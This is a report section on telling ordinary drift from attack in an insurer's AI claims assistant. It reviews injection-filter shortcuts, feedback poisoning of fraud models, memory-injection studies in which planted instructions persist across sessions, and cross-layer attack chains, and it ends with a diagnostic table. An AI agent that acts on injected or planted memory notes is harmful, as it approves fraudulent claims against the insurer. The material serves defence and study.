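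A filter can become unreliable without any update if the documents change. For example, the insurer may have trained its filter on emails, while claims now arrive through a web form as structured data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that format changes mainly cause false alarms, while the effect of a new subject, such as medicine or finance, depends on its vocabulary. Fomin (2026) offers an explanation in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained detectors on 18 datasets and found that 28 to 44 per cent of the features they relied on most were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. A detector may therefore have learned to recognise a certain collection of attacks rather than attacks in general. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter test, which sets the filter's threshold once, at a low false-alarm rate, and then tries the filter on datasets left out of training.

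The best evidence from deployment is the Bankr theft, which happened after a new version of the agent lacked the earlier version's block on instructions from Grok. The evidence on changes to the models themselves comes from tests.

### Attackers who cause drift

*FraudFox* (2026) describes an anti-fraud system, already used in online retail, that its designers built partly because fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection. The system also has to handle changes that fraudsters don't cause, such as a month in which fewer investigators are available.

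*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses the term "adversarial drift" for drift that attackers cause deliberately, and notes that it depends on the model in use. A hailstorm leads to the same claims for dented roofs whichever fraud model an insurer uses, but a fraud ring submits windscreen claims because that insurer's model approves them. Most drift detectors are designed on the assumption that drift doesn't depend on the model, so an attacker may be able to manipulate the detector as well.

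The ring can also influence the next version of the model through feedback poisoning. Suppose the insurer's recent records include 500 claims of a certain type, 50 of them fraudulent. A model trained on these records would learn a fraud rate of 10 per cent. If the ring added 500 small claims that staff labelled as honest, the model would learn a rate of 5 per cent and give lower fraud scores to the ring's larger claims of the same type. The records would show the same figures if 500 new, honest customers had made the small claims.

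*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how poisoned examples can slow a model's adjustment to a real change, make it overreact, or send it in the wrong direction. They can also look like the start of a new trend and take up the time of the people who label cases. The risk is greater when fraud is discovered late, because the insurer may already have retrained on the poisoned records. These are good reasons to think feedback poisoning could work, but they are weaker evidence than *FraudFox* offers for evasion.

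### Why an alarm can't identify malice

A drift alarm responds to a change in the data, and an attack can produce the same data as an ordinary change. Bayes' rule shows why a better alarm would not help:

odds of an attack after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | attack) / P(data | ordinary change)

Suppose one in ten past shifts were caused by organised fraud, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. The number of invoices for just under £500 then doubles. This would happen if fraudsters had discovered the payment tool's £500 limit, or if honest garages' supplier had set a new standard price of £495. If the doubling is equally likely under both explanations, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. A more sensitive alarm would detect the shift sooner but wouldn't change the odds.

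Evidence from outside the data can change these odds. The insurer rings the garages named on ten of the invoices, and four say they never did the work. If garages deny the work on 40 per cent of invoices in an organised fraud and 2 per cent otherwise, the odds of fraud rise to more than 900 to 1.

The false claims may raise no alarm if they look like honest ones, as the windscreen frauds did. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* concludes that monitoring alone cannot close this gap.

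### Injected text that stays in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. The claims assistant might record which garage a customer prefers. If an injected sentence makes it store a false note, that note can affect later claims that contain nothing suspicious.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) injected a single instruction into one tool result and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The instruction influenced later sessions with all five memory systems tested. Depending on the system, the agent pursued the attacker's goal at least once in 15 to 46 per cent of runs, and in 30 to 71 per cent when the researchers adapted the text to the system. The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. In that case, the agent acted on the instruction in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and with one memory system it never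 did.

Results also vary between models. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that GPT-5.5 stored false memories in up to 99.8 per cent of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to influence an agent's actions. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent across two agents and finds that existing injection defences do not solve the problem. One reason is that agents retrieve stored notes without checking where they came from.

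This kind of attack could look like drift to the insurer, because the assistant's behaviour would change while its weights, system prompt and incoming claims stayed the same. Yang and colleagues found that agents still completed most of their ordinary tasks, so the attack might have little effect on an overall score. They also found that agents copied injected instructions into new notes, so the effect could grow over time, and deleting the original note might not end it.

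The same symptoms can arise without an attacker. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a long conversation can gradually change an agent's behaviour even when nobody has told it to ignore its instructions.

Microsoft (2026) has seen people attempt this outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, it found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to make AI assistants remember a company as, for example, a trusted source. Most were behind buttons offering to summarise a web page. The prompts came from real businesses promoting themselves, not from criminals. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, so the count measures only attempts.

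### Faults that cross layers

Banerjee and colleagues divide AI systems into three layers. The application layer contains the models, their tools and the databases they consult, including the insurer's policy records. The software layer contains the frameworks and libraries that run and connect those parts, such as the library the insurer uses to extract text from invoices. The hardware layer contains the processors, memory and network, including the memory chips that hold the fraud model's weights.

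A fault in one layer can appear as a symptom in another. If an intruder used a flaw in the database software to add windscreen cover to a policy, the assistant would read the altered record and approve the claim, as it should given that record. An investigator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. Similar problems have already happened by accident. The compiler bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 was an ordinary software fault, but users saw the model get worse.

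Attackers may also combine faults deliberately. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a combination can require less access than one of its parts would alone. They sketch a chain in which injected text triggers a bug in a library, and the bug then disturbs the memory that holds a model's weights. This would let somebody who can only send text cause a hardware fault. The same team later showed in experiments that conventional software and hardware weaknesses can help an attack on a language model get past its protections (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026, *Cascade*).

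### A week of doubtful approvals

Suppose that each week clerks check a random sample of 400 claims the assistant has approved. They normally find about eight that the assistant should have referred to them, but this week they find 24. If nothing had changed, they would find more than 16 by chance in fewer than one week in 200.

The insurer should first hold all automatic payments and let clerks decide which to make. This is safe whatever the cause, although honest customers will have to wait. It should also copy the logs, the assistant's notes and the hardware error counts before anyone restarts a server or reloads a model, because a restart could destroy the evidence.

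Investigators can then replay last month's claims with the payment tool disconnected and the assistant's notes empty. If the decisions differ from the original ones by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the system has changed. If they match, the cause is more likely in the new claims or the stored notes.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | First safe response after holding payments |
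|---|---|---|
| The provider changed the model | Replayed claims get new decisions under the alias but not from the pinned snapshot | Return to the snapshot |
| Faulty or tampered hardware | A second machine gives the same claims different fraud scores, using the same weight file | Take the first machine out of service and keep its error log |
| Poisoned or mistaken retraining | The new fraud model passes old claims that the previous version flagged, and investigators had confirmed those as frauds | Restore the previous version and set the new training records aside |
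| Injected text in new invoices | Tool logs show unusual requests after certain attachments, and the requests stop when investigators remove a passage | Quarantine the attachments and search for similar ones |
| Injected text in memory | Replayed claims get normal decisions with empty notes and bad ones with the live notes | Switch off the notes |
| A flaw in ordinary software | The logged prompt doesn't match the original documents, or the tool did something the model had not requested | Isolate the server and return to the last release that passed its tests |
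| Fraudsters who have adapted | Replayed claims get normal decisions, and investigators confirm that many new approvals were fraudulent | Investigate a random sample before retraining |
| An ordinary change in claims | Replayed claims get normal decisions, and the new approvals turn out to be genuine | Review the clerks' idea of a doubtful claim |

All of this evidence has limits. Using a pinned snapshot doesn't rule out the provider as the cause of bad decisions, because its servers may have changed. Confirming outcomes can take months, unless a quick check, such as phoning a garage, is enough.

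More than one cause may be at work. Suppose the investigators take 200 old claims that the assistant should refer to a clerk, run them ten times in each of four arrangements, and count the average number it wrongly approves:

| Model | Empty notes | Live notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 4 | 5 |
| Current version | 4 | 14 |

In this case, the assistant had stored a false note on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model on Wednesday. The old model mostly ignored the note, but the new one follows it. If the insurer had tried only the old snapshot, wrong approvals would have fallen to five, and the insurer would probably have blamed the update and closed the case. The note would still have been there when it next changed models. If it had only cleared the notes, the problem would also have seemed solved, but the insurer would have kept a model that follows false notes more readily than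 the old one. The insurer needs to delete the note and any copies, use the logs to find the email or invoice that planted it, and stay on the old snapshot until a newer version passes the injection tests with notes in its memory.
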